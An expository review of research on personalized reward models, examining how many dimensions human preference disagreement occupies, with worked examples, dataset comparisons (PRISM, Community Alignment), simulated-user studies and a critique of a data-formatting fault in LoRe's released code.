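# How Many Dimensions Individual Differences in Preference Occupy: The Evidence from Per-User Reward Models

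## What the rank of disagreement means and how it is estimated

Developers train AI assistants partly on human choices. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A second system, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any response, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it usually gives a response the same score for every user.

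People who compare the same responses often disagree, and a single score can at best match the majority's preference. Per-user reward models score responses differently for each person, but one person supplies only dozens of choices, perhaps a few hundred, while a reward model normally needs thousands. Most designs therefore assume that preferences lie in a low-dimensional space, so that a few numbers can describe a new user's taste. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and support it by citing work on a five-factor model of musical preferences. If the assumption holds, ten or twenty answers from a new user reveal much about their taste, but if it fails, the numbers added for each user mostly fit noise.

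Whether human disagreement has this shape is an empirical question, but the answer depends on how "number of dimensions" is defined, because different definitions give different counts on real data.

### From choices to a matrix

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, is the usual way to convert scores into choice probabilities. If one response has reward r₁ and the other r₂, a person picks the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gap r₁ − r₂ is the log-odds of picking the first response. The probability of picking it is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3.

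Two people who assign identical rewards to a pair of responses, with a gap of 1 between the two rewards, still pick different responses 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), so raw disagreement between annotators is not by itself evidence that their tastes differ.

The per-user form replaces the single reward with

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

φ(x, y) is a list of K scores for response y to prompt x, one from each of K basis reward functions that all users share, and w_u is a list of user u's K weights. The log-odds that u picks y₁ over y₂ are then w_u · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)). *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes this form from collaborative ranking, a method for recommending items to people who have each compared only a few of them. Some other per-user reward models feed a user embedding, a vector of numbers learned for one user, into a nonlinear network. In those models, the length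 of the embedding is a looser equivalent of K.

The log-odds form a matrix with one row per user and one column per comparison. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number of preference patterns that can be scaled and added to produce every row. Under the linear per-user form, the rank is at most K. A singular value decomposition finds such patterns and orders them by size. These sizes are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are nonzero.

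Estimated matrices practically never have singular values of exactly zero, so a plain count is useless on them. The effective rank is a softer count: divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and take exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Three equal singular values give 3, and one that dwarfs the others gives a number close to 1. The measure is good at exposing near-duplicates. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built eleven directions for named concepts such as helpfulness, safety and formatting, and found an effective rank of only 3.48. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. (Text written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 defined those directions; no human choices went into them.)

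To illustrate how the count works, suppose four users each judge the same four comparisons. Each cell in a table gives one user's log-odds of picking the first response listed in one comparison.

| User | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The singular values are about 6.3 and 4, so the matrix has rank 2 and an effective rank of about 1.95. The larger singular value comes entirely from what the four users have in common, so the effective rank doesn't mean that the population has two tastes of nearly equal weight. The column means (2, 1, 1, 2) are the population direction in this toy case, the part of the reward that all users share. Subtracting them leaves the per-user deviations, which are (1, −1, 1, −1) for A and B and (−1, 1, −1, 1) for C and D. These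 deviations follow a single pattern with opposite signs, so the rank is now 1. These users have two dimensions of preference and one dimension of disagreement, and a researcher could report either number.

### Why rank and accuracy come apart

No cell in the table is negative, so no user leans against the majority. A and B are indifferent on comparison 2, and C and D are indifferent on comparison 3. A model that uses only the means picks the first response every time, and a model that has each user's exact preferences can do no better. Both match about 77% of the choices such users would make. This is the accuracy ceiling here, the highest accuracy any model could reach given how often people contradict themselves.

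The second dimension is still real. It improves the predicted probabilities, cutting the average log loss from 0.53 to 0.46, but it does not change held-out accuracy, which is how often the model picks the response the user chose in comparisons not used for fitting.

If the shared part shrinks to a quarter of its size, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and the deviations stay the same, the rank remains 2 and the effective rank falls slightly, to 1.81. But A and C now favour different responses in every comparison, and the population direction alone matches 57% of choices, against 72% for a perfect per-user model. The benefit of personalization therefore depends on how large the deviations are relative to the shared part, which the rank does not measure. If accuracy stays flat as K grows, extra dimensions may still exist but seldom reverse a choice.

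Suppose a user's true reward is a direction v in the space of response embeddings (the vectors by which a language model represents text), and a model scores responses with a slightly different direction v′, at an angle θ to v. Let Δ be the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a comparison. The model gets the comparison wrong when Δ · v and Δ · v′ have opposite signs, which depends only on the projection of Δ onto the plane of v and v′. If the differences are Gaussian and equally spread in all directions, this projection is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane. The signs differ in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, so the model gets a share 2θ/2π = θ/π of comparisons wrong.

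The share of flipped pairs, θ/π, is 4.5% at a cosine of 0.99, about 14% at 0.9, and a third at 0.5. When choices are noisy, accuracy falls by less than θ/π, because the user is nearly indifferent between the options in many of the flipped pairs.

The formula implies two limits on personalization. If a user's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the population direction, even a perfect per-user model gains at most 14 points. A personal direction fitted from a few dozen choices also has error, so it serves the user better than the population direction only if it is closer to the user's true direction.

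Real embeddings, however, are far from equally spread, which makes the raw cosine misleading. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices from five countries, into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.372, so θ/π predicts opposite verdicts on 38% of pairs. Yet the two directions did almost equally well on one half's held-out pairs (0.670 against 0.672), and their scores correlated at 0.924. The directions differed mostly along axes on which responses hardly vary. Using the correlation of the scores in the formula instead of the cosine gives 12.5%, which is more believable but also assumes roughly Gaussian scores.

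### What K counts in different models

"K = 2" can mean different things in two papers, depending on which user weights they allow. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, while Eldagla and colleagues allow weights of either sign. If one user rewards what another penalizes, a model with signed weights can represent both users with a single basis reward function v, but a model with non-negative weights needs two, v and −v.

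Eldagla and colleagues checked this on simulated users, whose labels they computed from planted reward directions. With one column, the signed model scored 0.89 and the non-negative model scored 0.51, which is chance. The non-negative model reached 0.89 with two columns. In general, non-negative weights need K + 1 columns to reach every direction that K signed columns reach. Requiring the weights to sum to one has the same effect, because K columns then leave only K − 1 ways for users to differ, and at K = 1 all users are the same. An improvement from K = 1 to K = 2 in such a model may only mean that the model can now represent a first dimension of disagreement.

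The basis reward functions, which form the columns of a matrix V, are also not unique. For any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves all rewards, and so all predictions, unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues' factorization had the same ambiguity, which let some parameters grow very large, so they added a penalty on the size of the user weights to stabilize the fit.

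The matrix for the four users above can be factorized in several ways that suggest different interpretations. One factorization uses the patterns (2, 1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and is naturally read as common quality plus one axis of taste. Another uses (3, 0, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 0, 3), and is read as two types of person. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one rules out the first description but does not make the second unique, since (4, −1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, −1, 4) with weights of ¾ and ¼ also reproduce the matrix. The choices can determine the space that the columns span together and each user's resulting reward. Names for single columns, such as "the formality axis", need further justification.

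### Three sources of disagreement

It helps to write the log-odds of user u on comparison j as a sum:

log-odds(u, j) = m_j + a_u · b_j + s_uj

The term m_j is the population's leaning. The product a_u · b_j covers the shared dimensions of taste, axes on which many users differ. The vector a_u gives the user's position on those axes, and b_j gives the comparison's. The term s_uj is stable individual taste, a preference that the person repeats but that fits no axis shared with others. The third source, occasion noise, enters when the log-odds become a choice. It is the variation in one person's judgements of the same item at different times, whether from near-indifference, inattention or a change of mood.

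The shared dimensions are all a model can learn from other users. The low-rank design estimates these axes from thousands of people's choices, so it needs only a few answers from a new user to estimate the short list a_u. Other people's choices, by definition, carry no information about stable individual taste. A model could still learn that taste from the person's own history, given enough choices and a taste that carries over from one prompt to the next. Occasion noise can't be predicted from any amount of data, whether from that person or from others.

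Shared dimensions produce a few large singular values in the matrix. Stable taste unique to each individual can add at most one further axis per person, so its variance is spread thinly over the whole spectrum. Occasion noise spreads in much the same way, and the two can be told apart only if the same person judges the same items more than once. A low estimate of rank is therefore compatible with people differing a great deal in ways unique to each of them.

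Whether a taste counts as shared or individual also depends on who is in the sample. A dislike of answers that open with a compliment may belong to only one person in a group of 50 but be an axis shared by thousands in a user base of millions. The comparisons matter as much as the people, because if the candidate responses don't differ along an axis, we can't learn people's preferences on it from their choices.

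Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that this happens in practice. They sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and looked for answers reflecting traditional values, or "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Between 60 and 80% of the sets contained none. They then had a GPT-4o judge label responses to one collection of prompts according to each value, and trained models on the judge's choices. An 8-billion-parameter model trained towards traditional values beat its original version 56% of the time when the training candidates came from the 21 models, and 81% when one model had written four deliberately different candidates. Because the judge supplied the labels, the result concerns what a model can learn from the candidates and is not evidence of what people want.

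### PRISM and Community Alignment

Most of the evidence from real annotators comes from two datasets.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Judgement | a score for each response | a choice of one response in four |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and had them talk with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, though the instructions steered two thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversy. In the first turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from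 the highest-rated model. These answers were more alike and received closer scores. Researchers convert the scores into preference pairs afterwards.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so different people almost never judged the same pair of responses. Some prompts were similar. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of prompts amounting to "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and preferences still differed within such clusters. But nearly every column in PRISM's users-by-comparisons matrix has a single entry. A model can link two users only through the embeddings of the different texts they read, so any rank estimated from PRISM depends partly on the embedding.

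Community Alignment was built to supply the overlap. Its annotators judged prompts from a fixed list before writing their own, and were told to rely only on their own opinion. On the fixed prompts, everyone working in the same language chose among the same four responses, a default answer and three that a Llama model wrote together when instructed to represent diverse values. Turns after the first used the annotator's own prompt, so the overlap covers only opening turns. At least ten people judged each of the 2,582 fixed prompts, which gives at least 25,820 overlapping judgements, or about 11% of the total; the true share is higher by an unknown amount. The instructions for generating the fixed prompts also excluded politics, hate speech, physical and mental health, and human rights. The part of the data best suited to measuring shared dimensions therefore omits many of the topics on which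 people would probably disagree most.

The Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 annotators. The paper that introduces it mentions 15,000 participants in its abstract, but they belong to a separate survey by the polling firm YouGov, with 3,000 people in each of the dataset's five countries. Each survey participant saw 20 prompts, with responses curated to vary along a named value dimension. Eldagla and colleagues, among others, describe Community Alignment as a 15,000-participant study, perhaps because of the abstract, though their analysis uses the annotators' choices. An earlier version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports almost 200,000 comparisons, collected before a second wave in autumn 2025. Because one choice among four implies three pairs, a count of pairs can be much larger than a count of choices without containing any more independent judgements.

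### Reading an elbow

A common way to choose K is to plot the singular values in descending order and look for an elbow, the point where the curve stops falling steeply. Shenfeld and colleagues report an elbow near six, and using more than six basis reward functions did little to improve accuracy at separating preferred from rejected responses. The prompts in that experiment came from PRISM, but a language model playing the users made the choices, about 50 per prompt, because the method needs different users to judge the same prompts and PRISM has no such overlap.

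Even with human choices, an elbow in the singular values would be weak evidence of the number of dimensions. We observe single picks, coded 0 or 1, rather than log-odds, and most cells of the matrix are empty. Random picks also produce a descending curve with a bend, because the largest few singular values of a random matrix are further apart than those that follow. A few very active annotators can produce additional large singular values. Coding picks as 0 or 1 can also inflate the count, because their expected values are probabilities, which can form a matrix of higher rank than the log-odds do. For example, log-odds of (1, 2) for one user and (2, 4) for another form a matrix of rank 1, but the corresponding probabilities form a matrix of rank 2.

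The remedy is to compute what the curve would look like if users had no tastes of their own. This is done by randomly shuffling the picks within each comparison among the people who judged it. The shuffle preserves who judged which comparison and what the majority chose, but removes any link between one person's picks on different comparisons. The estimate counts only those singular values in the real data that exceed nearly all of their counterparts across many shuffles. This procedure is closely related to parallel analysis in factor analysis. It generally excludes stable tastes peculiar to one person as well as noise, which is right if the aim is to count shared dimensions.

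This shuffle has no effect on PRISM because each column has only one entry. An alternative is to reassign whole comparisons, including the picks, to random users and refit the model, which preserves the population direction but scrambles individual differences. Eldagla and colleagues ran a harsher null on both datasets, flipping each human label with probability one half before refitting. Held-out accuracy fell to chance, as expected (0.506 on PRISM and 0.498 on Community Alignment). But on Community Alignment the size of the fitted population weights barely changed, from 1.136 to 1.124, so only the held-out accuracy showed that the model had been fitted to noise.

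## Simulated users with a known number of tastes

Flipping labels at random shows what an estimator outputs when there are no tastes to find. With simulated users, a researcher can test the opposite case by deciding how many tastes exist, generating choices from them and checking whether the estimator finds them. Simulation also removes the overlap problem, because any number of simulated users can judge the same pair of responses. It can't show how real people vary, because the researcher decides how the simulated users vary.

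### Seven planted attributes

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method, PReF, mainly on simulated users. Their Attributes dataset uses seven attributes, each with two opposite traits: verbose or concise, formal or informal, humorous or serious, engaging or unengaging, polite or rude, enthusiastic or demure, confident or uncertain. Each user prefers two traits from different attributes, which gives 84 users. GPT-4o played every user. It was told which two traits to prefer and chose between two responses to each of the same 100 prompts. GPT-4o had also written the responses to have contrasting traits, so the pairs differ on the same attributes that define the users.

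For each of the seven attributes, twelve users want one trait, twelve want its opposite and 60 have no preference. The table of planted weights (+1, −1 or 0 for each user and attribute) has seven equal singular values, so its effective rank is exactly 7. Likes and dislikes cancel on every attribute, so the planted weights contain no preference shared by the whole population. A single shared reward can therefore predict choices only through preferences that GPT-4o shows in every role, such as a possible dislike of rude answers.

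PReF fits its model to the users-by-comparisons matrix of choices in three steps:

1. A singular value decomposition keeps the K largest components, UΣVᵀ. The starting user weights are UΣ^½ and the starting scores for the pairs are Σ^½Vᵀ, so each singular value is split evenly between the two.
2. These scores exist only for pairs in the data. A neural network, built on a language model with half a billion parameters, therefore learns to reproduce them from the text of the responses.
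3. Training then adjusts the network and the user weights together to maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the choices, with a penalty on large user weights.

The first step matters because the likelihood contains products of two unknowns, weights and scores, and so has many local optima. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more between repeated runs. Fitting a new user is easier because the basis reward functions stay fixed, so estimating the K weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a single optimum. PReF also generates each question for the user, using the pair about which the current estimate is least certain. Fifteen such questions did as well as more than 40 random ones.

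With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF separated preferred from rejected responses 10 to 15% better than one shared reward, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The responses it selected also won more often against the initial model's, by over 25% on Attributes and about 10% on the PRISM-based data, as judged by a language model. A larger gain on Attributes would be expected when the planted tastes cancel out. A reward model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

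Shenfeld and colleagues then showed GPT-4 the responses at either end of each main axis and had it name the axis. Some names, including "Informal vs. Formal", matched planted attributes. But they had fitted eight basis reward functions to seven attributes, so the experiment tests prediction and partial recovery of the axes, not whether the method can determine that there are seven. The conditions were also favorable, because there were few tastes, many users shared each one, and the response pairs were written to bring them out.

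### The six-function elbow

The elbow near six in the PRISM-based data comes from the same kind of role-play. The PRISM participants had described their values, given demographic details and the system prompt they would give a model, and scored how much they care about qualities such as creativity or factuality. Shenfeld and colleagues selected 2,262 controversial prompts and took one response to each from the dataset. A small language model revised each response to suit a randomly chosen participant. For each pair, GPT-4o then read 50 participants' profiles and chose between the original and the revision on behalf of each participant. The resulting choices, about 110,000 in total, filled 3% of the matrix.

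The procedure follows *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), which built 1,586 fictional Americans from census records and had GPT-4 rewrite responses for them and judge the results. To check GPT-4's judgments, eighty people each received one of 20 personas and answered ten questions as that persona would. Their agreement with GPT-4 mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shenfeld and colleagues cite *PERSONA* as demonstrating a high correlation with human preferences, but the check shows only that people and GPT-4 have similar expectations about how a described person would choose, which could be true even if both rely on the same stereotypes. Nobody compared GPT-4's choices with those of a real person who fitted the description.

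So the six dimensions describe how GPT-4o's choices vary with the profile it reads. Even for those choices, the count of six is uncertain, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy with 40 answers per user, and more weights are harder to estimate from a fixed number of answers. They describe six as a trade-off between expressiveness and data efficiency, and the best number would presumably change if users answered more questions.

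The sparse matrix also limits what the spectrum can show. Suppose U users and M pairs form a matrix with a random share p of its cells filled, and the calculation centres the choices and treats empty cells as zero. Random-matrix theory implies that a component stands out from noise only if it explains more than roughly 1/(p√(UM)) of the variance in choices. This threshold is about 2% for the 80% of users and pairs in the training set. If twenty axes each explained 1% of the variance, none would be visible in the curve, though together they would explain a fifth of it. The accuracy plateau and the elbow agree, but both come from the same choices, so one is weak confirmation of the other.

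### A test with 28 volunteers

Only one of PReF's experiments uses human choices. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT, and gave each of them 30 comparisons. PReF used the first 15 to estimate the volunteer's weights on the basis functions learned from Attributes. Each of the other 15 paired GPT-4o's default answer with a revision chosen to fit those weights. The revisions had a win rate of 67% (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). A histogram of individual results for 25 participants shows that some almost always preferred the revision and others were close to indifferent.

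This is encouraging for PReF as a product, but it doesn't measure the rank of human disagreement. GPT-4o's choices had fixed the basis functions before any volunteer took part, and the experiment didn't vary their number. A volunteer whose taste lay outside the seven attributes could only appear indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for the weaker results.

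The experiment also lacked a control in which volunteers saw revisions chosen with somebody else's weights. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 67% came from fitting the individual and how much from revisions that most people would have preferred.

### Mixtures of ten reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, simulate users with existing reward models instead of role-play. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong language models, and scored every response with ten publicly available reward models. A simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of those ten scores. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are non-negative and sum to one.

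The rank of these users' rewards is therefore at most ten, however many users there are. Because the weights sum to one, the users can differ along at most nine dimensions. If a per-user reward model needs no more than ten basis functions on this data, it has recovered how the simulated users were built. That limit also applies to LoRe's scores on PersonalLLM.

When the Dirichlet distribution's concentration parameter, α, is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population splits into ten types. When α is large, every user weights the ten models almost equally. The expected squared distance between a user's weights and equal weights is 0.9/(1 + 10α), spread equally over the nine directions at any α. Changing α therefore changes how much users disagree but not the number of dimensions.

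Its effect on the benefit of personalization follows from the θ/π formula, where cos θ is the correlation between a typical user's scores and the average scores. Assuming Gaussian scores of equal variance, the table gives the share of pairs that the user's scores and the average scores rank differently. This share is also the most a perfect per-user model could gain over one shared reward. PersonalLLM users always choose the response with the higher score, so there is no noise to reduce the gain.

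| α | Expected squared deviation | Largest gain if the reward models are uncorrelated | Largest gain if they correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 39 points | 23 points |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 38 points | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 36 points | 18 points |
| 1 | 0.08 | 23 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9 points | 3 points |

Zollo and colleagues sampled 1,000 users at each of the three smallest values of α. Choices became more uniform as α rose, and at 0.01 the users clustered tightly around the ten reward models. Their personalization experiments all use 0.05, so they don't measure how the benefit changes with α. Under the table's assumptions, the benefit changes little within the range they sampled and falls steeply above it. *PAFO* (2026), a later study of personalized reward models, sets α to 0.001 to get stronger differences between its 100 simulated users. At that value,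 nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models.

Since the designer can choose α, a large gain on PersonalLLM is no evidence that personalization would help real people as much. Zollo and colleagues present their simulated users as a challenging test environment, not as a high-fidelity picture of human behaviour.

### Thirteen planted features

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear form as PReF, called a reward-feature model. Its simulated users judge responses by 13 features that a program can compute exactly, including response length, the share of adverbs, and the number of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, with a weight of +1 or −1, and always picks the response with the higher total. The model had to learn its own features from the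 choices of 20 to 100 of these users and then adapt to 500 new ones.

In the standard setup, with 60 raters, users like each feature with probability 0.7. The cosine between a user's weights and the population direction then averages 0.4, and at that value the θ/π formula predicts 63% accuracy for the best single reward. The shared reward model scored 62.6%. With 32 learned features, the reward-feature model reached 70.5% after ten examples from a new user, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90.

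These labels contain no noise, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%, but a model of the right form reached only 79% after 90 examples. When a per-user reward model falls short on human data, some of the gap may therefore come from features the model never learned properly, rather than from occasion noise or individual taste.

The number of learned features is also a poor guide to the number planted. Although 13 features generated every label, accuracy became nearly independent of how much the users disagreed only when the model had 32 or more. The tested sizes were as far apart as 32 and 128, so the comparison can't show exactly where accuracy saturates, but someone choosing K by accuracy alone would not have chosen 13.

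No experiment in the paper uses individual human raters. For what they call "groups of real users", Barreto and colleagues used reward models as the users, eight on one dataset and the ten from PersonalLLM on the other. They trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. Each reward model had learned from many people's pooled choices, so it represents an average, and these averages tend to agree. Barreto and colleagues therefore removed every example on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority. On the remaining examples, their model matched or beat the shared reward in most cases. They conjecture that its advantage would be larger with the people whose choices trained the reward models, which the experiment can't test.

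### More raters or more choices per rater

The same paper contains a theoretical result that does bear on human data. It bounds the difference between a model's average loss on its training data, L_S, and its average loss over the whole population of users, L_D:

|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

There are m raters with n comparisons each. W is the variance of a rater's loss across comparisons, averaged over raters, and B is the variance of the raters' average losses. For losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ).

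Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks W/n but not B, so with a fixed set of raters the bound approaches a constant above zero. Adding raters shrinks the whole expression at a rate of 1/√m.

Suppose W is 0.05, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Sixty raters with 30 comparisons each give a bound of 0.064. Unlimited comparisons from the same 60 raters lower it only to 0.061. Dividing the original total of 1,800 comparisons among 600 raters, three each, lowers it to 0.020.

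Learning shared dimensions of taste requires more than one choice per rater, because such a dimension shows up as a link between a person's choices on different comparisons. The bound, taken literally, favours one comparison per rater, but it covers only how well training loss represents population loss for a given model, not how well the data identify the basis functions. A sensible design for identifying them has many raters with at least a handful of choices each. The number of raters also limits how many dimensions can be found, since the differences among m raters span at most m − 1 dimensions.

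### Whether model-played users vary less than people

Simulated users leave out much of human disagreement by design. Those in PersonalLLM and in the 13-feature experiment have no stable individual taste and no occasion noise, because a short list of weights determines every choice. Role-play by a language model comes close to having the same limits. If two PRISM participants had written identical profiles, GPT-4o's simulations of them would have differed only by chance. A taste that the profile doesn't mention can enter the role-play only as a guess from the rest of the text.

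It is less clear whether role-play also compresses the shared dimensions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a simulated population's answers should vary along the same number of dimensions as the human population's, and gives reasons to doubt that they do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces the diversity of a model's output, and GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to some nuanced social-science questions.

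Barreto and colleagues found similar evidence. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict a simulated user's next choice from ten previous ones, and both models performed at chance. When the target was instead a helpfulness score computed by GPT-4, both were right 62 to 64% of the time, and leaving out the ten examples made little difference for Gemini, the only model also tested without them. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own judgement. PReF's simulations set an easier task because they state the desired traits or the profile outright, but a judge that partly relied on its own view would still make all the simulated users' preferences more alike.

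*PersonalLLM* also found little variety in role-play. Zollo and colleagues had one reward model score responses on behalf of 500 written personas. A majority of the personas preferred the same response on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for their own mixtures. However, this comparison measures only how much users disagree, and both sets of users are simulated.

Researchers who compare simulated users with people mostly compare how answers are distributed. Zollo and colleagues tested their simulated users on OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions with recorded human answers, and report a similarity of 0.839 to the US population, where 1 is a perfect match. The score compares the shares choosing each answer, one question at a time, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions the answers vary along. Suppose half of a population answers yes to each of two questions.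 If the same people say yes both times, the population varies along one dimension, and if the two answers are unrelated, it varies along two, but the shares are the same in both cases. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, also covers individual predictions, the link between demographics and opinions, and stability across models and topics, but its research questions don't include the number of dimensions. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews 63 studies with synthetic personas, of which only 22 explicitly discuss representativeness.

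Factor analyses of personality questionnaires come closer. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) summarizes two of them. One found a clear and broadly familiar factor structure in simulated answers, with some discrepancies. The other compared about 300 simulated respondents for each model and prompting method with 1,559 people. Llama 3 matched the human pattern better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. But language models were probably trained on a great deal of text about these questionnaires, including which items belong together, so they may reproduce the textbook structure but not the ways people depart from it.

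*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, measures the share of common variance that a single general factor explains. This measure is better suited to the question because the share should be higher for models than for people if models compress several traits into one.

All of these comparisons use survey or questionnaire items. Community Alignment's fixed prompts would allow a direct test on choices between AI responses. GPT-4o could play each annotator from a description and judge the same sets of four responses, and the simulated matrix would be given the same empty cells as the human one. The shuffling procedure could then count the components above noise in each matrix. If the human matrix had more, choosing K from the elbow in role-played data would give too small a K for people. If it had fewer, some of the components in the role-played data would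 come from how GPT-4o reads the profiles.

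## Accuracy at different basis and embedding sizes with real annotators

The most direct evidence from human choices about the number of dimensions would be a curve of held-out accuracy against basis size, at several amounts of data per user. Few researchers have published one. Most try several sizes and report accuracy only at the size that does best on validation data, which shows little about the shape of the curve. The clearest exception is Eldagla and colleagues' sweep on Community Alignment, where their signed model's accuracy stayed flat from K = 1 to K = 20.

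### LoRe on Reddit summaries and PRISM

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two collections of human choices. They passed each response through a frozen reward model, took the 4,096 numbers it computes just before its final score, and learned K linear scoring functions of those numbers. They chose K by cross-validation from sizes between 2 and 50, but did not publish the accuracy at each size. K = 1 would be a single shared reward under LoRe's constraint on the weights, and they fitted that separately as a baseline.

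In the first dataset, Reddit TL;DR, workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and each comparison is labeled with the worker's ID. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons, who averaged about 4,000 each. Twenty "seen" workers supplied 100 or 150 comparisons each for learning the basis functions, and 20 "unseen" workers supplied 50 each for fitting their own weights. The second dataset, PRISM, had 643 seen and 643 unseen users, with fewer than four training comparisons per person on average.

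The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over 20 random splits. It includes two rival methods. PAL describes each user as a mixture of K prototypes, and variational preference learning (VPL) compresses a user's choices into a code of 512 numbers. The Reddit columns average over seen and unseen workers.

| Model | Sizes tried | Reddit, 100 per seen worker | Reddit, 150 per seen worker | PRISM, seen users | PRISM, unseen users |
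|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward | none | 56.8 ± 1.2 | 56.8 ± 1.3 | 58.8 ± 1.1 | 57.3 ± 1.2 |
| One shared reward | 1 | 60.0 ± 1.3 | 63.7 ± 1.2 | 64.0 ± 1.0 | 61.0 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 512 | 62.9 ± 1.2 | 63.1 ± 1.3 | 64.6 ± 1.0 | 58.2 ± 1.2 |
| PAL | 2 to 50 | 64.5 ± 1.2 | 64.1 ± 1.3 | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 59.0 ± 1.2 |
| LoRe | 2 to 50 | 65.6 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.0 | 71.0 ± 0.9 | 71.0 ± 1.0 |

On the Reddit data, LoRe's lead over the shared reward shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.8 when each seen worker supplies 150 comparisons instead of 100. LoRe improves by 0.9 points and the shared reward by 3.7. The shared reward has 4,096 weights to fit with 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons, so part of the original gap was probably due to a poor fit rather than differences in taste. Each worker had about 2,000 training comparisons, so Bose and colleagues could have tested whether the gap closes with more data, but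 they stopped at 150. The 20 splits also reuse the same 40 people, so the standard deviations understate how much the result might change with other workers.

With 20 seen workers, 20 basis functions already allow every worker a completely separate reward, so values of K above 20 are redundant on this data. If accuracy didn't change between K = 20 and K = 50, that would follow from the number of workers and would not be evidence about their tastes.

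The PRISM result is harder to believe. At K = 50 each user has 49 free weights, and even a few weights are hard to estimate from four comparisons. Yet LoRe beats the shared reward by ten points on unseen users, compared with 2.4 points on Reddit, where unseen workers supplied 50 comparisons each.

Such a gain would need a sharply divided population. Suppose users belong to two equally large camps that favour opposite responses on half of all comparisons, and each person follows their camp 80% of the time. Suppose also that the model already knows the axis separating the camps exactly and only has to place each new user on it. The model can then identify a new user's camp correctly from four comparisons about 81% of the time. Accuracy rises by about nine points over a shared reward, which is still slightly less than the published gain.

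### The formatting fault in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that accompanies LoRe and found a fault in how it prepares the data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The template that turns a conversation into model input then printed the list with its brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the formatting. The held-out pairs had the same fault, so testing on them couldn't expose the problem.

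The fault also made all the basis columns converge on the direction that encodes the formatting. Anyone who measured the rank of the fitted basis would have found a single dimension and might have mistaken it for agreement among users.

Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically and discarded 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response. Held-out accuracy then fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model, and the basis no longer collapsed. They don't name the dataset behind these two figures in their appendix, but it was probably PRISM, since they had to recompute their PRISM embeddings because of the fault and the pretrained reward model's accuracy there is 0.590.

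They also corrected a second fault. LoRe's code can regularize the basis towards the pretrained model's reward direction, but the released version extracted a column from an internal layer instead. This made the regularization meaningless and the code's "pretrained reward" baseline an arbitrary direction.

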